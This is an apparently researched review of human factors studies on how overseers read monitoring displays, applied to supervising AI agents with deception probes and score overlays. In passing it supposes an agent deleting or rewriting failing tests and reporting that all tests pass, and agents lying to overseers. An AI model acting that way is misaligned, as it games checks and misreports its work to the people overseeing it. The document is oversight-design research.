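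Showing more by default can make people less likely to overrule an AI system when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this effect when people saw separate AI advice for each type of input instead of a single piece of advice. Adding an explanation in words did not measurably reduce how likely people were to overrule wrong advice. It raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the version, although the evidence for this gain is borderline.

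Adaptive displays have the most direct experimental support, but the experiments tested tutorials. Kalyuga describes software that gave students short tests during a lesson and replaced worked steps with problems as they improved. Students who used it learned more than students whose lessons did not adapt, by 0.46 standard deviations in an algebra study and 0.55 in another study. It may not matter much whether the learner or the software controls the adaptation. In a study of air traffic control training, trainees who chose their own tasks did about as well as those whose tasks the software chose, and both groups did better than one given a fixed sequence.

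A tutorial can adapt to a learner because it contains the right answers. Monitoring software usually lacks them, so it would have to test overseers on runs with planted faults. It could also treat speed as a sign of skill and remove help from someone who was merely approving everything quickly. If two overseers discussed the same run, one might refer to a note missing from the other's screen.

A fixed display avoids that confusion and lets people learn where everything is. Explanations could then be given mainly during training. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which studied teams of people and AI agents, hints at this. The 14 teams without explanations scored 125 on average, compared with 114 for the 24 teams with them, but teams that heard spoken explanations improved 2.4 times as fast. Neither difference was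 statistically significant, so it is still a guess that explanations help people learn and later hinder them.

All three options can fail when an overseer misses a detail that is usually unimportant. Suppose a probe's developers tested it only on English text, and an agent switches to French halfway through a run. A note about the probe's limits is somewhere in the display:

| Display | Where the note is | Why the overseer might miss it |
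|---|---|---|
| Detail on demand | Behind a click | Nothing on the screen suggests clicking |
| Adaptive | Gone, because the overseer did well on English runs | The overseer may not remember that it exists |
| Fixed, with training | Always above the scores | The overseer stopped reading it weeks ago |

The adaptive display's failure is the worst of the three because it hides the note from the people whose judgement others are most likely to trust. A permanent link to everything the software has hidden would reduce the danger. An automatic warning beside the French passages' scores would also reduce it, but would cover only the limits that someone has thought to check.

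For other limits, the designer has to weigh the time spent reading the note on every run against how often it matters. If the note takes five seconds to read and an overseer reviews 200 runs a day, reading it takes about 17 minutes a day. If it could change the decision in two of those runs, the overseer spends roughly eight minutes reading for each one. That might be worthwhile for an agent that can move money but not for one that sorts photographs.

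## What supervisors miss when information is overlaid

Overseers can also miss things because of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often players in white shirts pass a ball, and about half of them don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. This also happens outside the laboratory. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard.

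An overlay could reduce this problem or make it worse. It lets a person read information without looking away from the scene, but it also gives them one more thing to look at where an unexpected event might occur.

Experiments with learners, including those that found benefits from overlays, test people on what the lesson was supposed to teach. A supervisor also has to notice things that nobody mentioned. Suppose a supervisor reads a transcript shaded according to a deception probe, and the agent honestly reports sending a contract to the wrong client. Because the report is honest, the probe should not respond, and the most serious mistake in the run is left unshaded.

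### Freezing the task to ask questions

Situation awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Researchers usually measure it with a method Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. They freeze the task without warning, blank the display and ask people questions about all three levels. People answer from memory, and researchers compare their answers with what was happening in the task.

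Someone overseeing a coding agent might be asked which file the agent is editing, whether the user asked for that change, and what the agent will do next. This is a stricter test than asking people how aware they felt. Its weakness is that after the first freeze, people know what later questions might cover and may start watching for it.

### A search with a robot dog

Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare an overlay with a phone in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*. Thirty people took part in a mock search-and-rescue mission in a cluttered room. A four-legged robot went ahead and identified which tables they should visit. At each table they worked on a word puzzle for a set 30 to 60 seconds while the robot kept exploring.

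Half of the participants saw an overlay through Magic Leap 2 glasses. A red sphere hovered above the robot and stayed visible when furniture hid the robot. Arrows on the floor showed the next 4.5 metres of the robot's route, a dashed line led to the next table, and a small map in the corner of the view showed the same information. The other half had the same map on a phone. They also wore the glasses, without the overlay, for eye tracking.

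The researchers froze the task three times, each time when something in the surroundings needed attention. First a remote-controlled car drove across the participant's path, then an obstacle at head height came into view, and finally a stranger walked in while looking at a phone. At each freeze, the researchers asked the participant three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings.

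At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with the overlay knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with the phone (p = 0.02). Correcting for three tests would leave this result just short of significance. The other two questions about perceiving the robot showed no significant difference. Qu and colleagues think the second question was too easy, and that by the third freeze the robot was close enough to hear.

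The overlay did not significantly improve understanding of what the robot was doing or prediction of what it would do. It also made no significant difference to answers on any of the nine questions about the surroundings or to workload ratings. With groups of 15, the study could detect only large differences, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

The eye tracking, which worked for 28 of the participants, suggests why the overlay did not help people notice more around them. These are average shares of the time their eyes rested on something:

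| Where people looked | With the overlay | With the phone |
|---|---|---|
| The map | 35.0% | 64.7% |
| Overlay graphics | 28.3% | – |
| Physical surroundings | 29.8% | 29.4% |

People with the overlay spent about 30 percentage points less of their time on the map, but they spent nearly all of that time on the overlay's graphics instead, even though the designers had tried to make the graphics less distracting by adjusting their brightness and keeping the lines on the floor still.

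People with the overlay agreed less strongly that the interface drew their attention away from the room (3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.3). They also tended to be more confident that they would notice unexpected changes (3.0 compared with 2.5, p = 0.09), but they answered questions about the surroundings no better. Overseers may likewise feel more aware with an overlay when they are not.

In this test, people with the overlay also had a map, so they had most of the information twice. None had used see-through glasses more than twice. Qu and colleagues expect the graphics to require less direct attention with practice, but have not tested this. Meanwhile, they recommend drawing less, for example by replacing a continuous line on the floor with signs at important points.

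A study of drone pilots also supports showing less at once. In *SafeSpect* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), 15 experienced pilots inspected a building using a tablet, a fixed overlay, and an overlay that switched between an inspection view and a safety view. The switching overlay reduced cognitive load and improved situation awareness without making the inspection worse.

However, the drone study took place in a simulator, where the computer draws both the scene and the overlay. Qu and colleagues suspect that this makes both easier to attend to than with real glasses, whose graphics stand out from the world behind them. Switching also requires software that can detect when safety needs attention. A drone can measure its distance from a wall, but software that monitors an AI agent may not detect the problems that should trigger the switch.

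### Surgeons and the clip they did not expect

Surgeons sometimes operate with overlays that show where arteries and nerves lie beneath the visible tissue. Hults and colleagues reviewed four experiments that tested whether people using such guidance miss unexpected objects. In one, by Marcus and colleagues, 50 medical students and junior doctors searched a model head for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The head also contained a surgical clip that nobody had mentioned:

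| Guidance | People who noticed the clip |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Three views of the brain on a separate screen | 4 of 10 |
| Solid overlay | 2 of 10 |
| Wire-mesh overlay | 4 of 10 |
| Partly transparent overlay, shown on request | 4 of 10 |

People using the separate screen missed the clip as often as people using two of the three overlays. With the separate screen, 40% noticed it, compared with 10 of 30 (33%) across all three overlays. The guidance itself may therefore make surgeons miss things, whether it is overlaid or shown on a separate screen. Every form of guidance made people faster and more precise, and someone who goes straight to the aneurysm has less time and less reason to look at anything else.

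In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver containing a loose screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position. Of the 17 with an ordinary camera view, 12 noticed at least one of these, compared with 1 of the 15 who had an overlay. This result has the same ambiguity, because the people without the overlay had no guidance at all.

Dixon and colleagues' later experiment separates the two explanations better because all 50 participants had the same navigation information. Of the 25 people who saw it on a second monitor, 15 noticed the screw, compared with 8 of the 25 who saw it as an overlay. This is the best evidence from surgery that an overlay itself makes people notice less, although a difference of that size between groups of 25 is of borderline statistical significance. Almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve.

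The fourth experiment found no effect of overlays. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of an operation, with a solid overlay, a wireframe overlay or none. About a quarter noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, and about 90% noticed a suture in the middle, whichever version they saw. Whether they had another task mattered more. Only 3 of 39 people counting instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 16 of 34 who only watched.

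Hughes-Hallett and colleagues suggest that guidance added work in the earlier experiments because participants had to keep the tracking equipment in view of its camera. If so, the harm came from operating the guidance rather than from seeing it. That would fit cognitive load theory, but nobody has yet varied overlay and load separately while participants handle the equipment themselves.

Hults and colleagues warn that most of these experiments may not have measured inattentional blindness. To measure it, the object must be entirely unexpected, the main task must not require finding it, and researchers must check directly whether people noticed it. Three of the four experiments used two unexpected objects, and someone who spots a screw may start looking for other oddities. Marcus and colleagues used only one, but did not explain how they decided whether someone had noticed it. In Dixon and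 colleagues' first experiment, only 4 of the 32 participants reported anything unusual when asked an open question, while 13 recalled the screw or the nerve when asked about them specifically. The groups were also too small to show whether experience helps.

The patient suffers whether the missed problem was expected or unexpected, but the distinction matters for prevention. Tests of attention and memory predict how well people divide their attention between things they know to watch for. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 articles in which such tests hardly predicted who would notice something unexpected. A company therefore could not solve the problem by hiring overseers who do well on these tests.

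### Head-up displays

Aviation researchers have studied this problem longer. A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, so the pilot can read it without looking down at the instruments. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price reported a simulator experiment in which pilots practised many landings with such a display before another aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway. Some continued to land as if the runway were clear.

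Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled all the studies they could find that compared the same information on head-up and head-down displays. The head-up display was better for most tasks. It was worse for detecting events during the final approach, but only if the events were entirely unexpected.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, later pooled results from flight simulators to estimate how often pilots missed unexpected events:

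| Event | Missed with a head-up display | Missed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 36% | 27% |
| Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% |
| First unexpected event in an experiment | 37% | 48% |
| Later unexpected events | 40% | 28% |

Overlaying information reduced detection of events outside the window by 9 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. The reduction for later events was also significant. Detection of the first and most surprising event was higher with the overlay, but not significantly. That seems to contradict Fadden and colleagues, who found that overlays reduced detection only for complete surprises.

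Wickens and colleagues suspect that another display distorted the comparison. Several of the studies without a head-up display used a "highway in the sky", which draws the planned route as a path through the air. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) reports that pilots using the highway missed 45% of events outside the window, compared with 22% for pilots without it. In all ten studies behind those figures, the highway was on a panel below the window. A separate display that holds attention can evidently do more harm than an overlay, which fits Marcus and colleagues' results with a separate screen.

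These percentages combine studies that differed in their pilots, events and flights, so they are weaker evidence than a single controlled experiment. Many of the studies also tested pilots flying alone, while an airliner has two. Hooey and colleagues suggest that when one pilot uses a head-up or highway-in-the-sky display, the other should look outside. Similarly, one overseer could read a run with the scores and another could read it without them, though this would double the reading.

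Expectation made a larger difference than the head-up display. Pilots missed half of the events outside the window that came as the first surprise of the experiment, but only 23% of later ones. Hooey and colleagues therefore recommend training that reminds pilots of what could happen. Overseers might similarly practise on runs with various kinds of planted fault, including faults that no probe is designed to detect.

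Designers can also help people miss less by making symbols behave like part of the scene. Fadden and colleagues found an advantage for symbols aligned with the view outside, and an experiment at NASA suggests why. In *Performance Benefits with Scene-Linked HUD Symbology*, Levy, Foyle and McCann (1998) had 14 students fly a simulated aircraft along a winding line of markers on the ground while staying at 100 feet. A gauge fixed in the middle of the screen helped them hold their altitude, but they followed the line less accurately than they did with no gauge. Gauges that seemed to stand on the ground, and moved with it as the aircraft passed, improved both altitude control and path following.

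These gauges helped as much up to 150 feet to the side of the line as they did on it, so the benefit didn't come from being close to the line. Levy and colleagues conclude that people can attend to two things together more easily when both move as parts of one scene.

Proximity can even do harm when the symbols stay still and the scene moves. In *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001) gave 32 men a similar flying task with the altitude shown as a number on the screen. The men followed the line worst when the number lay directly over it. The harm disappeared when the number was about 8 degrees away, or 9 centimetres on that screen.

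This is the opposite of what the split-attention effect suggests. Foyle and colleagues tentatively propose that people looking at two things in the same place may not realise which one they are attending to, while having to move their eyes makes them aware of it. The two tasks were also separate, because a pilot doesn't need to know the altitude to see the line.

A later meta-analysis by Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay versus Separate*, supports this distinction between tasks. It combined 82 results from 17 studies. Overlays made people faster and no less accurate when they had to combine information on the display with information in the world. Separate displays made them more accurate when they had to focus on only one. Shading might therefore help an overseer judging a deception score but hinder one who needs only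 the text.

### AI marks on medical images

Arrows and boxes that point to possible targets can also be wrong or incomplete. *Head up versus head down* (2003) describes an experiment in which people searched a scene for targets using a head-mounted or handheld display. An uncluttered head-mounted display helped them find the targets it pointed to but not the others. When the head-mounted display also showed irrelevant information, they detected targets less well than with the handheld display.

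Radiologists now use software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays, and recent studies have tracked their eye movements as they use it. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Half of the mammograms came from women with breast cancer.

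| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rating a cancer as more suspicious than a healthy case | 93% | 97% |
| Share of the breast looked at closely | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The radiologists became more accurate while looking closely at about a seventh less of the breast. That is more efficient if the AI system has marked everything important. But the study measured how well they detected breast cancer, so it doesn't show whether they overlooked anything else. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers raised the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence.

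Marks do not always narrow a search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible lesions. When a box correctly marked a lesion, they found it 1.3 seconds sooner, but then spent longer on the image, and the share of the lungs they looked at was about 10 percentage points higher. All three read the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so they may have looked more partly because they were new to the task.

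This experiment also shows what happened when the marks were wrong. The radiologists knew that the boxes were imperfect, because the researchers had told them to expect 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The counts below follow from the published percentages and give correct readings out of 12, first without boxes and then with them:

| Type of image | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
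|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with no box | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Lesion with no box, and a false box elsewhere | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| No lesion, but a false box | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |

The boxes made little difference to two of the radiologists on these images, but Radiologist 2 followed them almost completely. This radiologist found 16 of the 24 lesions in the first two rows without boxes and 2 with them.

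With the boxes, Radiologist 2 almost stopped finding lesions that the boxes missed, but still improved by the usual measures. This reader found 97 of the 120 lesions with the boxes and 95 without them, and raised fewer false alarms over the whole set. The total was higher with the boxes because the reader found 95 of the 96 correctly marked lesions, compared with 79 without them. A test of a monitoring display could conceal the same change if it reported only overall accuracy.

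Radiologist 2 was also the fastest of the three, with a median of 5.2 seconds on correctly marked images, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the others. This reader was also the fastest without boxes and still found most of the lesions, so haste may not explain the reliance on the boxes. Three people are far too few to settle whether it does, or to estimate how many radiologists would behave this way.

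These misses are closer to overreliance, in which people accept what the software marks and assume that the rest is clear. They are probably not inattentional blindness, because the radiologists were looking for lesions. Eye tracking cannot fully separate the two, because people can look at something without noticing it. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues, described by Hults and colleagues, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans missed an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. More than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Similarly, an overseer may look at every sentence of a transcript without noticing what one of them means.

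### Untested inferences about shaded transcripts

A transcript with shaded tokens is more like a marked X-ray than like the view from a cockpit. It stays still, the reader can return to any part of it, and the software that marks it is sometimes wrong. The radiologists' results therefore suggest that some overseers would miss faults in unshaded sentences. But a shaded sentence often makes little sense without the sentences before it, so an overseer may have to read much of the unshaded text anyway. No one has tested whether this would help overseers notice faults in those sentences, or whether they would read them only for context and overlook the faults.

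Moving the scores to a separate table might not help either. The surgical guidance and the highway in the sky both suggest that people can miss things because they are following guidance, even when it is not drawn over the scene. Removing the scores would avoid this problem, but it would also make deception harder for the overseer to detect.

The findings about movement are harder to apply. Shading scrolls with the text, much as Levy and colleagues' gauges moved with the ground, while a panel at the side of the screen stays still. But people mostly stop scrolling to read, so this difference may not matter. Shading also doesn't cover the words the way Foyle and colleagues' number covered the line.

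An experiment could show the same run to three groups, one with no scores, one with scores in a table, and one with shading. The run would contain a few deceptive sentences that the probe flags and one serious fault of another kind, such as a contract sent to the wrong client. The researchers would count how many people in each group reported that fault and, separately, how many deceptive sentences they caught.

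Such an experiment would need about 291 people, 97 in each of three groups. That would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 60% of overseers noticed the fault without scores and 40% noticed it with shading. Planting several faults in each run would yield more data per person, but anyone who found the first would then be looking for others.

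## Displays for operators of complex systems

People who run power stations, ships and aircraft supervised automatic systems long before anyone supervised an AI agent. Researchers developed principles for these operators' displays largely independently of cognitive load theory. The two sets of advice agree in places, but supervising a system differs from learning about one in ways that change which layout is best.

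### Learning and supervising

Students in cognitive load experiments usually take a test when they can no longer see the material, whereas an operator makes decisions while looking at the display. Most of the evidence for the split-attention effect comes from such tests, so it is weaker evidence about operators' displays. For example, spread-out instructions in Jang and colleagues' study raised later test scores but did not improve accuracy during the work.

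A lesson also stays the same while the student reads it. A student who loses their place in a diagram can find it again, but an operator who looks away from a gauge may return to a different number, with no record of the old one. The average effects in the meta-analyses come mostly from static material, so they are a poor guide to how much integration would help with a changing system. The benefit could be larger, because the system keeps changing while the operator searches.

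The redundancy effect is risky to apply in control rooms because designers know what information operators will need only for faults that somebody has foreseen, whereas a teacher writing a lesson knows its subject and therefore what the student needs. For example, two gauges that measure the same water level by different methods normally agree, so a textbook designer would remove one, but control room operators need the second gauge for when the two disagree.

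Students in these experiments often had only minutes with the material, while an operator's shift lasts for hours. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (2026) describes how automation has moved much of this work from manual control to monitoring. For most of a shift, nothing may go wrong. Cognitive load theory treats unnecessary mental work as something to reduce, but too little work also leads to boredom, low vigilance and more errors, according to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a 2026 review. A display that reduces load helps a busy operator but may not help an idle one.

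### What to place together and what to keep apart

In *The Proximity Compatibility Principle* (1995), Wickens and Carswell argue that information used for the same task or mental operation should appear close together. Readings can be close in this sense by sharing a colour or forming one shape, as well as by being near each other. The principle also holds that separate displays should work better when people have to judge one piece of information alone, which Carswell had already proposed in *Graphical Information Processing* (1988).

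An overseer deciding whether a deception score fits a sentence needs to see both, so the display should show them together. To check whether the agent is about to exceed its budget, the overseer needs only the spending figure, which should appear apart from the scores.

| What the reader has to do | Cognitive load theory | Proximity compatibility principle |
|---|---|---|
| Combine two sources | Place them together | Place them together |
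| Use one source and never the other | Remove the other | Keep them apart |
| Use each source alone, at different times | No clear prediction | Keep them apart |

The situation in the last row is common in control rooms, where an operator may need any of the readings at some point.

Three experiments with aircraft instruments tested both halves of the principle. People watched readings related to an aircraft's stability, then either predicted how likely it was to stall, which required several readings, or recalled the value of one. Recall did not require combining readings, so the split-attention effect gives no reason to expect layout to matter in that task, whereas the principle predicts that making the readings look related will impair recall. The effects of colour matched the principle's predictions, but those of distance did not. In both tasks, how close the relevant readings were to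 irrelevant ones mattered most. Beege and colleagues similarly found that labels on a picture can be too close to their unrelated neighbours.

The second half of the principle doesn't always hold, either. In another experiment, people answered questions about navigation and air hazards, with the two kinds of information in one display or in two. They answered faster with one display, especially when a question needed both kinds, and on those questions they were also more accurate. The single display required somewhat less scanning and left room for a larger picture, which outweighed the extra clutter. Separating information also takes up more space, which is limited on a laptop screen.

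Colour might link a transcript to a panel of scores when the two can't be side by side. If blue always meant the deception probe, an overseer could find its scores in the panel and its marks in the text without reading labels. The evidence is thin, though. In a study by Cammeraat and colleagues, matching colours made no difference to what students learned about car brakes.

### Drawing the relations a system must obey

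When a display puts readings next to each other, the operator still has to combine them. In ecological interface design, a framework that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, the display shows how the readings are related.

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) bases ecological interface design on Rasmussen's division of behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. An operator who keeps a needle steady without thinking is using a skill, and one who recognises an alarm and follows the procedure for it is using a rule. An operator facing a fault that no procedure covers has to reason from knowledge of how the plant works, which is slow and demanding. The aim is to support all three kinds of behaviour without forcing people to think harder than the task requires (Rasmussen and Vicente, *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework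 to Interface Design*).

Suppose water flows into a tank at 5 litres per second and out at 3, and the volume in the tank is rising by 1 litre per second. Water doesn't vanish, so

expected rise = inflow − outflow = 5 − 3 = 2 litres per second

missing water = expected rise − actual rise = 2 − 1 = 1 litre per second

A tank might have separate gauges for inflow, outflow and the rate at which its volume rises. All three readings may be within their normal ranges, so no alarm sounds, even though the tank is leaking 60 litres a minute. To detect the leak, the operator has to remember that the rise should equal inflow minus outflow, do the subtraction and compare the result with the third gauge. An ecological display would draw the expected and actual rise as adjacent bars. The bars match when nothing is leaking, but here the expected rise is twice as long as the actual one.

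The gap could come from a leak in the tank or from an outflow meter that reads 3 when 4 litres are leaving, and it doesn't show which. The display would reveal either fault even if its designer had thought of neither, because both break the same balance. A conventional alarm needs someone to have chosen a threshold for that particular fault.

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008), Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested ecological displays in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with six crews licensed to run the plant itself. They compared these displays with a computer version of the plant's original wall panels and with an improved version that added trend graphs. Each crew worked through six scenarios, three with faults that procedures covered and three with faults that procedures could not resolve. An expert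 scored the operators against solutions prepared in advance, first for the five to ten minutes before the first alarm and then for the half hour or so after it.

The ecological displays had a clear advantage only in monitoring for unforeseen faults before any alarm had sounded (p = 0.02 for the pattern as a whole). They made almost no difference with familiar faults or after the alarm, although the theory predicts that they should also help people solve unfamiliar problems after the alarm.

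Overseers of AI most need help with noticing unforeseen faults before any alarm. But only the turbine operators used the ecological displays, so the result comes from six people, each of whom encountered every combination of display and fault type once. The displays also differed in both the information they contained and how they drew it. Lau and colleagues think both differences helped, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

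Seeing more of a system can also make people interrupt it more. In a 2017 air traffic control simulation by Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (*Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC*), links in the ecological display led participants to take control from the automation whether or not it had made a mistake. A test of a monitoring display should therefore count interventions in sound runs as well as faulty ones. If a new display raises the number of runs that overseers stop from 6 to 8 out of 10 faulty runs, and from 1 to 3 out of 10 sound runs, the overseers may have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart.

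### Looking for a balance in an AI agent

A language model's internals obey exact relations as well. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, and an activation after a layer equals the activation before it plus what the layer added. A display could easily show these relations, but they would be of little use to an overseer because they also hold when the agent lies. If one of them failed, it would indicate a bug in the software.

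Other relations usually hold, but not always. A probe for truth may agree with the model's answers most of the time. A disagreement might be worth investigating, but it can arise because the probe is wrong or responds to something other than truth. When water goes missing from a tank, the explanation is always in the tank or its gauges, whereas two imperfect indicators can disagree when nothing has happened.

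The agent's work is a more promising place to look. Suppose a project has 124 automated tests and an agent is asked to add six, which should bring the total to 130. The agent reports that all tests pass, and the test software lists 126 passed, none failed and none skipped. The report is true, but four tests are missing, perhaps because the agent deleted the ones it could not get to pass. A 130-unit bar with a gap of four would show this at a glance, even to an overseer who had never considered that tests might be deleted. A similar balance applies to payments, since the money that left an account should equal the total of the approved invoices.

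These examples follow the logic of the water tank, but they still need testing with overseers. They also wouldn't reveal a fault that leaves the totals unchanged, such as when an agent keeps all 130 tests but rewrites four of them so that they can't fail.

### A clear display of the wrong quantity

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape through it. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The operators believed that the valve had closed, and water kept escaping for more than two hours.

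The light was easy to read, but it misled the operators. It would have misled them just as much, and perhaps more convincingly, if the designers had placed it on a diagram of the valve to avoid the split-attention effect. *Three Mile Island incident summary*, from IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and states that a command to close is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position.

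The operators also had to rely on a proxy for the water around the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that no instrument measured it, so they assumed that the core was covered as long as the level was high in the pressuriser, a connected tank. Because the level was high, they worried about overfilling the system and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had not cut the cooling.

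A simple water balance drawn from these instruments might not have exposed the leak, because the rising level was consistent with pumps adding water and a valve that seemed to be closed. The clue was that pressure fell while the level rose. The same combination had appeared at another plant, Davis-Besse, in 1977, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had analysed it more than a year before the accident. A display relating pressure to level could have made this pattern visible, but only if its designers had known it mattered.

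Layout did cause some of the trouble, because some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. The Commission also blamed training, procedures and the organisations involved, so a better control room might not have been enough.

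Software for monitoring agents can easily repeat the valve light's mistake, because a command is simpler to record than its result:

| What the software records | What an overseer may take it to mean | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| It sent a "stop" command | The agent has stopped | Whether any of the agent's processes is still running |
| The agent sent a "delete" command | The file is gone | Whether the file still exists |
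| The agent ticked off a task | The task is finished | Whether the result exists and meets the request |

The display should show the result of a direct check where one is possible. Until a check confirms that the agent has stopped, "stop requested" is a safer label than "stopped". Nothing measures an agent's intentions directly, the way a sensor measures a valve's position, so the label on a deception score has to make clear that the score is a proxy.

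### Showing what an automated agent is doing

Researchers who work on *agent transparency* study what happens when an automated agent shows people more about itself. A widely used model divides this information into three levels: the agent's aims and current actions, its reasons, and the results it predicts. In experiments, the agents are mostly drones, robots, vehicles and industrial controllers.

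van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. Nine measured situation awareness, with results divided between improvement and no effect. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload. The review draws a favourable conclusion for people who judge an agent's proposals and for those who supervise an agent and can step in. It does not extend this to people who only watch.

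Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments are the most relevant, because they tested licensed nuclear operators and changed where the information appeared. In the first two, the displays showed, next to the controlled components, what the automatic controllers were doing, and some extra screens gave more detail. In the third, an agent started up a whole plant, and separate screens listed its past and current actions.

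| Effect of more transparency | Controllers of single components | Agent running the whole plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reported workload | Lower | No difference |
| Noticing when the plant deviated from normal | Better | Worse |
| Situation awareness | Better in one of two experiments | No difference |

Operators with the agent's separate screens also checked the plant's own information less often. The type of automation changed along with the layout, so this apparent split-attention effect may have other causes. Watching an agent run a whole plant may be harder, or the screens may have reassured the operators that the agent had the plant under control. In the experiment where awareness did improve, the automation explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed, so content probably mattered too.

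Twelve of the 17 experiments tested people who were not experts in the work. Results also depended on how researchers measured awareness. In one experiment, transparency improved awareness scores when researchers froze the task and asked questions, but not when people rated their own awareness, perhaps because such ratings partly measure confidence. Better awareness doesn't guarantee better work. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two.

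A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues is more positive. According to Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, it found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also found that transparency made people depend more on automation, which helps only as long as the automation performs better than they do.

Most such experiments give people a recommendation along with the information behind it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They had 142 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, half of them with a recommendation. One group had only a map and the basic facts. A second group also saw bar charts comparing the vehicles. The software sometimes miscalculated the bars, and a third group saw how it had calculated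 them.

Recommendations made the students faster and more accurate, but worse at telling whether the charts were right. The charts made them faster and more trusting and lowered their workload, but significantly improved their choices only when shown with a recommendation, even though the students examined the charts more carefully without one. A monitoring display that prints "probably safe" above its evidence could likewise improve decisions on average while making overseers less likely to notice faulty evidence.

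Pharmer and colleagues tested two other kinds of transparency, using software that advised students how to steer a simulated ship away from a collision. The advice was wrong in 4 of the 32 cases that required a turn. In the first experiment, the instructions explained that the software took account of the rules for passing other ships. Students followed its advice more, and steered more safely, than those in an earlier study, but the earlier software had ignored those rules, so the advice differed as well as the explanation. In the second experiment, showing half of the students the software's confidence in each piece of advice had no benefit.

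An explanation that gives a simple rule is easy to remember, and an operator can use the rule to judge each piece of advice. An operator who sees a confidence of 70% cannot tell whether that particular piece of advice is wrong. The split-attention effect would still favour the confidence rating, because it appeared beside the advice, while the explanation came before the task. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) recommends that a system disclose its knowledge, its reasons, its next step and its uncertainty, but warns that showing everything can increase workload. The ship experiments suggest that the reasons may be more useful than the uncertainty, at least when the reasons are simple.

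### Long watches and rare faults

Vigilance is the ability to keep looking for something that seldom happens. Laboratory studies have found that it tends to decline during a monotonous watch, often within the first half hour. Complacency is a different problem, in which people check an automated system too little because it usually works. A complacent overseer may be alert and busy with something else.

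Both problems get worse as automation improves. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found a similar tradeoff. As automation took over more of a task, from gathering information to carrying out decisions, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that higher trees fall harder. AI agents have a high degree of automation, since they both choose actions and carry them out.

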